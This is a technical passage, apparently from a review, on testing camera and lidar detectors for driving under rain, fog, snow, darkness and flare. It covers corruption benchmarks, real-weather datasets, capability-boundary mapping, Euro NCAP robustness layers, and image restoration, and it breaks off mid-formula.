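Coverage of rain is patchy too. Robo3D simulates a wet road that returns fewer laser echoes, but no falling rain. DRIVE-C treats falling streaks and drops on the lens as separate corruptions, although on a real car they usually arrive together, along with spray and a darker sky. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their 27 corruptions can't cover such combinations. In one experiment they did combine two, and found a weakness that testing each one separately would have missed. With noise added to both its lidar and camera data, Focals Conv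 scored below lidar-only detectors, which camera noise can't affect.

Severity levels are also hard to interpret. The amount of pixel change is a poor measure of severity, since *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* found that fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves edges mostly intact, while a few wildly wrong pixels can ruin a detector's output. For one corruption in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), the light, moderate and heavy levels add 0.1%, 5% and 50% stray points. In natural rain, Linnhoff and colleagues saw false points on 0.15% of one lidar's beams and more than 20% of another's. The same rain might therefore count as light for one sensor and between moderate and heavy for the other.

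Severity levels are easier to interpret in physical units, because an engineer can compare them with a weather report. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images with rendered fog, defines its three levels by the share of light lost per metre. They correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres, and Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. The real fog in DENSE, a dataset from northern Europe, was thicker than any of these levels, with visibilities of only 20 to 100 metres.

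Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but the benchmarks give every corruption equal weight. In KITTI-C, rain makes up one twenty-fourth of the final score, the same share as a corruption that distorts the shape of the cars. A company operating in a rainy city such as Bergen would want quite different weights.

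Finally, developers can tune a model to the list. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions and provide four others for adjusting a model during development. Earlier experiments had shown that training on one type of blur or noise often fails to help with another, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Nobody enforces the rule, and a developer can also choose which results to report. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) evaluates its method on KITTI-C's rain, fog and sunlight but not on its snow, which was about as damaging as rain to most of the lidar and fusion detectors in that benchmark. It does also test the method on 442 scans of real fog from DENSE.

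### Do the gains carry over to unaltered photographs?

Even a perfectly realistic list of corruptions would leave out most of the conditions cameras are used in. So it matters whether models that handle artificial corruptions well also handle natural shifts, meaning differences between sets of unaltered images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluating 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used some method meant to make them more robust, and 30 trained on much more data.

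The researchers first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of images, and another's from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but it loses nearly three times as much. To deal with this, Taori and colleagues fitted the kind of trend line described earlier, β, to the ordinary models and defined effective robustness as the margin above it:

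ρ = (accuracy on the shifted images) − β(accuracy on the familiar images)

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, whatever its accuracy. The companion measure, relative robustness (τ), is the change in accuracy on shifted data that a method produces in a given model.

An example shows why both measures are needed. Recht and colleagues' line for the re-collected ImageNet predicts 74.2% for an ordinary model with 85% on the original. Suppose a training method lowers the model's accuracy to 80% on the original and 71% on the new set. The line predicts 68.6% for a model with 80% on the original, so ρ is +2.4 points. But τ is 71 − 74.2, or −3.2 points. The model is more robust than its original accuracy would predict, but it is less accurate on both sets than it was before.

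Ordinary networks often change their answer between nearly identical video frames. On such frames, networks trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so networks without this training were still the better choice.

Taori and colleagues calculated each non-standard model's effective robustness on corrupted images and on the re-collected ImageNet, and found a correlation of 0.24 between the two. When they used deliberately misleading images instead of corrupted ones, the correlation was −0.05. Many models did much better on corrupted images than their accuracy predicted, but no better than predicted on new photographs. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were somewhat better predictors than the other corruptions, but models trained with them gained no substantial robustness to new datasets.

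Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help reliably. On the re-collected ImageNet, the best model trained on extra data beat the trend by 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images fell slightly below it. Models trained on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate but stayed on the trend.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected in the published reviews (2020) that the study relies mostly on ImageNet. This is a serious limitation for driving. The re-collected ImageNet contains ordinary photographs, not images taken in rain or through a dirty lens, and Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop in accuracy on it to a harder selection of pictures. There is little reason to expect resistance to noise or fog to help with harder pictures. The models also lay so close to the trend line (R² rounded to 1.00) that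 they hardly differed in effective robustness, so there was very little for the corruption scores to predict.

Some training on artificially altered images did carry over when the new images looked more different. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, a combination of two such methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, beat the trend by 11.2 points. Taori and colleagues say that particular corruptions might predict particular natural shifts, but they object to using the average over a long list of corruptions as a general measure of robustness.

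### What driving data shows

Street scenes in real bad weather give a fairer test, and the first results were mildly encouraging. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* trained Faster R-CNN on clear daytime or clear-weather images from BDD100K, with and without repainted copies. The copies had raised the score on the artificially corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2. On real images they raised it from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. The direction was the same each time, but the real gains were a fifth of the artificial one or less. (The rain result says little, since many images tagged as rainy show only a wet road and the detector lost almost nothing on them.)

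The most direct reply to Taori and colleagues comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. They then scored the same models on ACDC, a set of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average scores on the two correlated at 0.759, and they concluded that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones. The results for single conditions are much more uneven:

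| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted the ranking in real fog better than simulated fog did, which suggests that it matters little whether the simulated and real conditions share a name. These correlations also use raw scores. A better segmentation model does better on both simulated and real images, so the correlation would be high even if resistance to corruption didn't carry over at all. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of accuracy first, so their 0.24 and this 0.759 measure different things. The 0.759 supports using artificial tests to choose between models, but it doesn't show that improving a model's artificial score will improve its real one. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the analysis with the same two datasets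 and reaches the same conclusion, so it adds little independent support.

A correlation also can't show whether the simulated loss is the right size. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared sizes directly. They drove about 700 km around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar and two radars, and labelled 10,117 frames. They trained detectors on clean drives, then tested them on real bad weather and on clean drives altered with several published suites, including Dong and colleagues' toolkit and two others, MultiCorrupt and RoboDepth. The table gives the AP of a camera detector, SMOKE, on cars:

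| Condition | Real | Dong's toolkit | MultiCorrupt | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 31.5 |

SMOKE scored 38.8 on images from Robo3D, which leaves camera data unaltered, so this is presumably its clean score. It kept most of that score in two of the three simulated fogs, but only a fifth in real fog. The simulated results were closest to the real ones in light snow, while those for strong light differed from each other by a factor of two.

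The lidar results show why these comparisons need caution. The lidar detector PointPillars scored 54 in real light snow and 58 in moderate snow, but only about 33 on what appear to be unaltered clean scans. Snow doesn't improve lidar, so the snowy drives must have contained easier traffic. The three snow simulations gave scores between 15 and 33, but the higher scores in real snow don't show that the simulations were too harsh. Differences in traffic may also have affected the camera's score in fog, though harder traffic alone seems unlikely to explain a fall to 7.9. Several scores in the study also recur exactly across different conditions, so small differences between scores mean little.

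## Tests in real weather and the search for a detector's limits

Recordings made in real fog or rain avoid the question of whether simulated weather is realistic. But researchers have to wait for that weather, and the images are hard to label because the street is barely visible.

### Driving the same route twice

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) published *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 street images from Switzerland, about 1,000 each in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They drove each route in the bad conditions and again on a clear day, logging the camera's GPS position. Software then aligned the full sequences of positions from the two drives, because picking the nearest GPS point for each frame can go wrong where a route loops back on itself. Each image taken in bad conditions therefore has a clear-day partner showing the same street from nearly the same spot.

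People use the partner images to help label each pixel as one of 19 classes, such as road, sidewalk or person. They first label the bad-weather image on its own and leave blank whatever they can't identify. Then they use the clear partner and the original video to fill in the gaps and correct mistakes. The whole process takes 3.3 hours per image. Pixels that are still unclear stay blank and don't count towards the score, so the benchmark leaves out some of the worst-degraded parts of its images.

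ACDC also keeps its conditions apart. Its foggy drives took place in daylight without rain or snow. Real weather often combines conditions, and Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) recorded such combinations in *MUSES*. Their 2,500 labelled images include 250 each of fog, rain and snow at night, and about 333 of each by day. The car also carried a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of full frames. Annotators used this extra data to label objects that drops or darkness had hidden from the ordinary camera, and spent an average of 4.6 hours on each image. The team put a water-repellent coating on the window in front of the cameras and wiped it regularly, so MUSES probably understates the harm from drops on the glass.

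### What models score in each condition

Segmentation benchmarks calculate TP / (TP + FP + FN) for each class, counting pixels instead of boxes, and average the result over the classes. This score is called mIoU. The table gives it for several models on ACDC:

| Model | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet (2021) | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
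| HRNet (2021) | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| SegFormer-B5 | Cityscapes | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| REIN | Cityscapes and clear-weather ACDC | 83.5 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| LiDSeg (2026) | Simulated fog, then ACDC | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 |

The HRNet scores come from Sakaridis and colleagues, the SegFormer scores from *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), the REIN scores from *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) and the LiDSeg scores from *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026). The rows don't all use the same ACDC images, so comparing conditions within a row is safer than comparing models across rows.

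HRNet scored 80.4 on the clear-weather images of Cityscapes but only 35.3 on ACDC as a whole. After training on ACDC, it scored 75.0 there. Most of the 45-point loss therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar, not because they lacked information. Newer models lose much less without that training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, reached 75.7 with labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images, slightly more than HRNet with ACDC's labels. They suspect that their method works less well in severe darkness.

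Night has the lowest score in every row. REIN scored 78.6 on clear-weather ACDC images, about the same as in rain and slightly more than in snow, but 21 points more than at night. Training on all of ACDC's conditions raised its night score only to 62.1. Leta and colleagues point out that darkness brings sensor noise and uneven artificial light, and leaves little fine detail to recover.

Rain at night seems to be harder still. *RT-SDGOD* (2026) tests object detectors in four conditions absent from their training images, and describes rain at night and at dusk as more severe than daytime fog or clear nights.

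### What recordings cannot isolate

REIN scored five points higher in fog than in clear weather, so the foggy images were probably easier in some other way, as the snowy drives around Beijing seem to have been. The paired drives don't solve this problem, because cars and pedestrians move between drives. Leta and colleagues call perfectly aligned pairs nearly impossible to record for this reason. A researcher therefore can't run a detector on both images and count the cars that the fog hid. The camera position also differed in ACDC. It was in front of the windshield at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow.

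Testers also cannot control the strength of real weather. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their drives in which the condition was intense, so the dataset is a hard test but has no series of images from light to thick fog. Researchers can use it to find that a model does badly in fog, but not the visibility at which it starts to do badly.

### From an average to a requirement

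An average score helps a developer choose between two models, but an operator must decide whether a car may rely on its camera in tonight's fog. For that, the operator needs a minimum acceptable performance and a way to find the conditions in which the detector achieves it. The limit of those conditions is called the detector's capability boundary. PCD, the rain distance measure described earlier, applies the same idea to the distance to the object alone.

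Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, based a requirement on the distance a car needs to stop:

stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, a car's stopping distance is about 26 m on dry asphalt, where the friction between tyre and road is 0.75, and 51 m on wet asphalt, where it is 0.25. The researchers simulated a car approaching a stop sign and ran five detectors on the images. The average confidence for the sign had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m away, and then stay at least that high.

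The first set of tests covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects in front of the sign, and a second set of 1,056 used harsher conditions. Low light, from fog and a low sun, worsened detection the most. Detection also got worse in a small number of drives with a real car, but there were too few drives to check the simulation in detail.

The researchers used the dry-road distance in all their simulations, including those with rain. A detector that first recognizes the sign at 30 m passes this test, although in their example a car on wet asphalt would need to brake about 20 m earlier.

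Confidence is also a weak basis for a requirement. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, show a night image from ACDC in which Faster R-CNN draws an almost perfect box around a train but labels it a bus, with a confidence of 0.999. A vehicle that the detector misses has no box and so no confidence score. The paper sets its requirement in terms of F1 instead, which counts missed vehicles as errors.

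### Mapping the boundary with edited images

Li and colleagues' method, ALONSO, starts from all 7,481 labelled KITTI images. Software estimates the depth of each pixel and then adds fog, low light, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, alone or together. Each condition has nine strengths from 0 to 1. In fog of strength s, the share of light that crosses d metres is exp(−0.06·s·d). If visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of the light remains, it is 100 m at strength 0.5 and 50 m at full strength.

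The researchers combined up to three of the five conditions, but never rain with falling snow, which gave 4,201 settings including clear weather. The edited images need no new labels. Labeling even 100 recorded images for each setting would take about 1.9 million hours, at the 4.6 hours per image that MUSES needed.

In each test, Li and colleagues run one detector on the whole image set in one setting. The detector keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25, and a box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled vehicle is at least 0.5. They add up the hits, misses and false boxes over all the images and calculate a single F1. The detector passes if its F1 is at least 0.65.

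They tested three off-the-shelf detectors:

| Detector | F1, clean | F1, fog 0.5 and low light 1.0 | Loss | Settings passed, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 0.139 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 0.071 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 489 |

YOLO11s did best on clean images but was the only detector to fail in this mixture of fog and darkness, so choosing it for its clean score would have been a mistake for foggy nights. The margin is small, though, and such reversals are rare. YOLO11s passed where Faster R-CNN failed in 769 settings, and the opposite happened in only 28. RT-DETR-L lost the least in fog and darkness but passed in only 12% of all settings. Its clean score is just above the requirement, and the rain and snow edits must lower it more than fog and darkness do.

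The requirement is lenient. Li and colleagues chose an F1 score of 0.65 because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached on clean images, not because it makes a car safe. At that score, a detector with equal numbers of misses and false boxes misses 35% of the vehicles.

### Combined conditions

The same data show how much a test of one condition at a time can leave out. For each detector and each set of conditions, Li and colleagues checked whether the detector fell below 0.65 at any strength:

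| Conditions varied together | Cases (detector and set of conditions) | Cases with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 5 |
| Two | 27 | 19 |
| Three | 21 | 19 |

The detector passed two thirds of the single-condition cases even with the condition at full strength. When three conditions were combined, it almost always failed at some strength. An evaluator who tested fog, darkness and rain only separately could therefore approve a detector that fails when they occur together.

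Combined conditions can cause a detector to fail even when each is mild. In one KITTI frame, YOLO11s passed with fog at strength 0.25 and with low light at strength 0.25, but when both were applied it found only one of four vehicles.

### Choosing which settings to test

Three conditions with nine strengths each give 729 combinations, and testing one detector on all of them means processing about 5.5 million images. ALONSO reduces this work by testing mainly the settings that would best help locate the boundary.

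After each test, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the F1 of every untested setting. It assumes that similar weather gives similar scores, so its estimates are most certain near settings already tested. Each estimate has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, from which the probability of passing is

p = Φ((μ − 0.65) / σ)

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The product p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the outcome is at a given setting. It is 0.25 when passing and failing are equally likely and close to 0 when the outcome is nearly certain. ALONSO sums this product over all untested settings and chooses the test that should reduce the total most.

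Suppose YOLO11s has already been through seven tests with fog and low light. At fog 0.5 and low light 0.875, its estimated F1 is 0.658 with a standard deviation of 0.078, so p, the probability of a pass, is 0.54. Testing this setting should reduce the total by 0.25 there and by 1.28 at the other settings, because their estimates become more certain. The measured F1 is 0.643, a fail. A later test at fog 0.375 and the same low-light level gives 0.668, a pass. A straight line between the two results puts the boundary at a fog strength of about 0.465.

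ALONSO treats a setting as undecided if it is untested and its 90% range includes 0.65. It stops when at most 10% of the settings are undecided after each of three consecutive tests. Li and colleagues tried this on 19 cases with three conditions, starting each from ten different sets of first tests. On average, it stopped after 69.3 of the 729 tests. In 188 of the 190 runs, it wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing ones. With randomly chosen tests, only 44 runs met both limits.

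An older rule called expected feasibility, which favours settings likely to score near the requirement, already achieved much of this saving. It stopped after 68.2 tests on average and met both error limits in 174 runs. The saving also depends on the number of conditions. To reach a similar accuracy, ALONSO needed a little under a tenth of the tests with three conditions but about 60% with one.

In each of its two unsuccessful runs, ALONSO missed one failing setting for Faster R-CNN, out of six in one run and thirteen in the other. A small group of failures can easily lie between the tested settings, and these may be the most important failures for a safety engineer to find.

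### Borrowing a boundary

A company might hope to map one detector and use the result for another. Li and colleagues tested this on 304 settings that lay between the nine strength levels. For this comparison they used the same evenly spaced tests for every detector:

| Boundary used | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The detector's own | 0.95% |
| Another detector's | 34.5% |
| Shared shape, adjusted to the detector's general level | 12.3% |
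| The same, with three times as many tests | 5.2% |

The adjustment helps when one detector scores lower than another everywhere. It can't represent a detector that handles fog well and darkness badly, which is why the error was still five times as large even with three times as much testing. A software update could change a detector in the same way, so a developer who retrains one would probably have to map its limits again.

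### Predicting the boundary for a new view

A boundary for the whole image set describes an average KITTI street and may not fit the street a car is on. ALONSO therefore also predicts the boundary for a single frame from its clear image. A network trained on other frames predicts the F1 for all 729 settings, and the method then adjusts the prediction using measured results from similar-looking frames in the same drive.

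Without any test on the new frame, the method correctly predicted whether the detector would pass or fail in 77.76% of the settings, compared with 66.00% from using the drive's average for every frame. Four tests on the frame itself, one in clear conditions and three in mixed weather, raised the accuracy to 81.95%. Of the settings where the detector failed, the method wrongly passed 22% before these tests and 16% after them, so an operator who relied on its predictions would still sometimes use the camera when they shouldn't.

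Single frames also give noisy estimates of a detector's limits. With fog and low light both at 0.25, YOLO11s found two, then one, then two of four vehicles in three consecutive frames, so its F1 went from 0.67 to 0.40 and back. Even on clear images, the decision changed between neighbouring frames in 11% of cases.

The choice of test frames also inflates the reported accuracy. Li and colleagues held out frames at random, so most had neighbours from the same stretch of road among the reference frames. When they instead held out a continuous stretch and copied the results of the most similar remaining frame, the error rose from 24% to 39%, slightly worse than using the drive's average. The method has therefore not been shown to work on a new road.

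All the weather in these tests is synthetic, and Li and colleagues say that transfer to natural weather on a new route remains an open question. The edits leave out glare and drops on the glass. In the Beijing recordings described in the previous section, real fog lowered a camera detector's score far more than three types of simulated fog did. If ALONSO's fog is similarly mild, its boundaries overstate the conditions the detector can handle.

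### The robustness layers of Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP, the organization that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, introduced its own test of varied conditions in 2026. Its standard crash-avoidance tests take place on a track with precisely controlled speeds and positions. The new protocol adds "robustness layers", which change the conditions around the same scenarios. They come in two groups:

| Group | What varies | Usual evidence |
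|---|---|---|
| Perception | Type and look of the other road user; rain, fog, dirt, ice and humidity; darkness, sun or headlight glare; surrounding clutter | Often data from public roads |
| Decision and control | The driver's steering and pedal use; the other road user's speed, acceleration, starting position and heading | Generally track tests |

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how the layers that can be tested on a track affect a front camera and a long-range radar. They mounted both sensors on a saloon that robots drove towards a target car. Satellite positioning gave the true distance to within 2 cm. For each distance, they calculated how often each sensor detected the target and how far off its reported position and speed were.

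Darkness did the most harm by far. At night the camera detected the target less often and misjudged its distance and speed more. A change in the target's heading also reduced the camera's detections between 100 and 150 m and increased its distance errors closer up. The radar, which doesn't need light, was hardly affected, apart from larger sideways errors when the target's heading changed. In most of the tests with a crossing car, neither sensor detected the car early enough for any effect of the layers to be visible.

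Perez and colleagues, one of whom works for Euro NCAP, conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting their control software instead of buying better sensors. The results support this only for the layers they tested, and even there the camera did much worse at night. They left out rain, fog, dirt and glare because Euro NCAP assesses these with data from public roads, but based on earlier studies they expect these conditions to have a significant effect. Road data has the same weakness as ACDC, since nobody can repeat a drive with the same traffic but slightly thicker fog.

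## Cleaning the image before the detector sees it

When a detector fails in glare, rain or fog, an engineer can try to give it a better image. Hoods, coatings, wipers, washers, heaters and exposure control change what the sensor records. Restoration software instead makes the recorded image look clean before the detector processes it. Neither requires a new detector, which matters to a company that can't retrain the one it bought.

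### Hoods, coatings, wipers and exposure control

A hood keeps light from outside the camera's view off the lens. If the lens is 3 mm wide and sees 30° to either side, a 20 mm hood that just clears the view fully shades it from any lamp more than about 36° off the axis. The hood can't block a low sun straight ahead, because the sun is then inside the picture, and it doesn't stop dirt on the windshield in front of it from scattering light into the lens.

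Anti-reflective coatings weaken the reflections between glass surfaces, but Wu, He and colleagues (2020) note in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* that applying them to every surface is expensive and can rule out coatings that resist scratches and fingerprints. On a lens exposed to the road, resisting dirt may matter more than weakening reflections, because fingerprints and dirt add so much flare.

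At high speed, a wiper passes the camera about twice a second, so a camera recording 12 frames a second takes about six frames between passes, each with more drops on the glass than the last. Side and rear cameras usually have no wiper, but some have washers that spray liquid or air at the lens. Liquid removes mud but leaves drops until air or wind clears them. Heaters take time to melt ice and evaporate condensation, and they don't remove dried dirt.

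Exposure control can prevent saturation. In the earlier example, a road with a brightness of 120 and a dark car at 100 both hit the sensor's maximum of 255 when glare added 160. Halving the exposure time would record them as 140 and 130, and the car would be visible again. But a shorter exposure also collects less light from the dark parts of the scene, where a pedestrian in shadow may be lost in the noise. Many cameras therefore combine a short and a long exposure in one frame. Changing the exposure does not remove the glare, because it scales the glare and the scene by the same factor, so the contrast between road and car stays at 0.04.

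### Training a network to remove flare

A network can learn to remove flare by training on pairs of images that show the same scene with and without it. Such pairs are hard to photograph because a photographer can't remove the flare without changing the light on the scene. Wu and colleagues instead made the pairs by adding pictures of flare to clean photographs. The results are realistic because flare is extra light on top of the picture.

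They began by collecting pictures of flare on a black background. For scattering, they simulated 125 dirty lens openings with random dots and scratches and calculated how a lamp would look through each, which gave 2,000 images. For reflections, they put a phone camera in a dark room with a bright lamp and turned it through 150°, taking a picture every 0.15°. They then doubled those 1,000 pictures to 2,000 by interpolating between them.

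During training, a program makes the brightness values proportional to the light, as in the ISO flare test, then adds a randomly chosen flare picture to one of 24,000 clean photographs. The training procedure adjusts the network until its output for the flared image is close to the clean original.

The flare pictures also contain the lamp, so a network trained this way tends to erase the lamp along with its flare. Wu and colleagues ignored pixels above 99% of maximum brightness during training, then pasted these pixels from the original image back into the output. The network also worked on phone lenses it hadn't trained on, but did less well with a fisheye lens, which produces different reflections. That is a limitation for cars, whose parking cameras often use fisheye lenses.

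Finding lamps with a brightness threshold misses small or dim ones, which the network then deletes, and can mistake an overexposed streak for a lamp. *Flare7K++* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the threshold with labels. Its dataset has 7,000 computer-drawn flares and 962 photographed through phone lenses smeared with fingers, cloth, water and oil. Each flare comes with a separate image of the light source alone. The network produces one image of the scene with its lamps and one of the flare, which must add up to the input. It keeps small lamps better, but Dai and colleagues warn that it may still remove distant street lights and lit windows, which look like the bright spots that reflections cause.

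*FlareX* (2025) makes the training images more realistic. It offers 9,500 flare pictures of 95 types and adjusts their brightness with the law of illumination:

E = I · cos θ / d²

The amount of flare depends on the lamp's strength, its distance and the angle at which its light arrives. A lamp of the same strength, at the same angle but twice as far away, causes a quarter of the flare. The dataset also contains 3,000 image pairs rendered from 60 three-dimensional scenes. Networks trained on it still leave visible traces of flare when the lamp is extremely bright and the flare covers much of the picture.

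These networks do worse when the light source is outside the frame, as the sun often is for a car's camera. *LightsOut* (Tsai, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to extend the picture and paint in the missing light source. The flare remover processes the enlarged picture, and the added border is then cropped off. The generator takes 50 steps per image, and Tsai and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation.

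### Rain and fog

Networks for removing rain and fog follow the same plan with a different overlay. For rain, a program draws streaks or drops on clean photographs. For fog, it estimates the distance d of each pixel and calculates

foggy image = t · clean image + (1 − t) · A, with t = exp(−β·d)

A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. Some older methods estimate t and A from the picture with simple rules instead of a network, then solve the formula for the clean image.

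### Scoring a restored image

Researchers compare a restored image with the clean original using two scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is the highest possible pixel value, usually 255, and PSNR is in decibels. If every pixel is off by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. Cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB.

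The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows, x and y:

SSIM = (2μ_x·μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² its variance, σ_xy the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. In each pair of bracketed factors, the first compares brightness and the second compares the pattern. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

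Flare removal has improved steadily as measured by PSNR. On 100 pairs of real night photographs, the flared images had a PSNR of 22.6 dB. The method of Wu and colleagues raised it to 24.6 dB, and the best network trained on Flare7K++ reached 27.6 dB. On a newer set of 100 pairs, one type of network scored 23.6 dB after training on Flare7K++ and 25.5 dB after training on FlareX. On photographs with no light source in view, painting in the missing lamp raised the Flare7K++ network's PSNR from 26.3 to 28.4 dB.

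The scores depend on the quality of the clean reference. For older test sets, photographers dirtied the lens, took a picture, wiped the lens and took another. Wiping doesn't stop reflections inside the lens, so the "clean" picture may still contain flare, and a network that removes it loses points. FlareX blocked the lamp with a small paddle of the kind opticians use for eye tests, and left the paddle's area out of the score. It also compared two networks on both kinds of test. On the older Flare7K images, people preferred the newer network's result in 96% of cases, but it had the higher PSNR in only 67%. On the new images, the figures were 95% and 93%.

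Even with a perfect reference, neither score measures how well a detector will work on the filtered image. Suppose a filter erases a distant pedestrian covering 10 by 25 pixels of a 1280 × 720 image, and each of those pixels is off by 50. The MSE over the whole image is only 0.68, so the PSNR is almost 50 dB, far above any result in the last two paragraphs. SSIM would stay above 0.99. A filter that made the entire image slightly too bright would score 28 dB but might not affect the detector.

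### Dehazing and detection scores

In *FriendNet*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether dehazing helps a detector. They added simulated fog to photographs of everyday scenes and retrained published dehazing networks on them. They then ran the cleaned images through YOLOv7-tiny, a small detector trained only on clear images. They repeated the test on 101 street photographs taken in real fog.

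| Processing before detection | PSNR (dB) | mAP, simulated fog | mAP, real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 76.3 | 33.8 |
| DCP (simple rules, no network) | 13.8 | 78.1 | 32.2 |
| AOD-Net | 16.1 | 72.9 | 28.1 |
| LD-Net | 21.0 | 75.8 | 33.2 |
| FFA-Net | 25.4 | 78.6 | 32.7 |
| SFNet | 26.8 | 78.4 | 33.6 |
| MSBDN | 28.9 | 78.0 | 33.3 |
| PSD | 31.0 | 78.9 | 31.4 |
| gUNet-T | 32.2 | 78.6 | 32.5 |
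| FriendNet | 32.9 | 79.3 | 37.7 |
| None, but detector trained on simulated fog | not given | 78.1 | 34.7 |

In simulated fog, six of the eight existing methods helped a little, but a higher PSNR did not reliably mean a higher mAP. DCP had the worst PSNR, 15 dB below MSBDN's, yet a slightly higher mAP than MSBDN. In real fog, all eight lowered the mAP. One likely reason is that the simulation made fog thickest at the centre of each picture, regardless of the distances in the scene, so the networks learned to remove an unrealistic kind of fog.

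FriendNet, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, trains the dehazing network with the detector's errors as well as its own. The detector's weights stay fixed. The training procedure minimizes

total loss = restoration loss + 0.4 × detection loss

The restoration loss is the difference between the output and the clean photograph. The detection loss measures how badly the detector does on the output, so it heavily penalizes erasing a pedestrian, even one that covers few pixels. The network also receives a map of the boxes that the detector found in the foggy image, which directs its processing towards likely objects.

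In simulated fog, the detector with FriendNet scored within 0.4 points of the 79.7 it scored on clear images. In real fog, FriendNet was the only dehazing method that helped, raising the score by 3.9 points. Half of that gain comes from motorbikes, and the 101 photographs contain only seven of them. On cars, which make up 425 of the 735 objects, the detector scored 63.4 with FriendNet and 63.6 without dehazing. The detection loss is a sensible idea and the results are encouraging, but the test is too small to show how much it helps on a real road.

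### The Ghent test of flare removal

Most papers on flare removal, including FlareX and *LightsOut*, support their claims about detection with only a few example pictures. In *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Willems and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of flare removal on detection over a large set of images. They made six versions of each of the 10,000 validation images in BDD100K, adding one flare to daytime images and up to six to night images. They then ran YOLOv5, which had been trained on BDD100K without added flare, on these images before and after the Flare7K++ network processed them.

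Removing the flare raised the AP for cars from 0.641 to 0.680. Ma and colleagues call this gain inflated, because most of the flares they added came from the same public collection that the network had trained on. In some of their examples with real flares, the network left much of the flare in place. It also made some traffic lights almost invisible and distorted the colours of others. The published AP after flare removal covers only cars, so the 0.680 doesn't reflect any lost traffic lights.

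The network took 191 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, and a second removal network took 201. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 5 metres in that time. In the PaniCar study described earlier, the Flare7K++ network was faster but didn't noticeably improve detection.

Ma and colleagues propose leaving the image alone and correcting the detector's confidence scores. Their program keeps almost every box the detector suggests, even those with a confidence of 0.0001. It cuts each box out of the image, and a small network estimates how strongly flare has affected it, as a single number m. A second, tiny network takes the original confidence a together with m and estimates

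new score = log( p(a, m | real object) / p(a, m | false box) )

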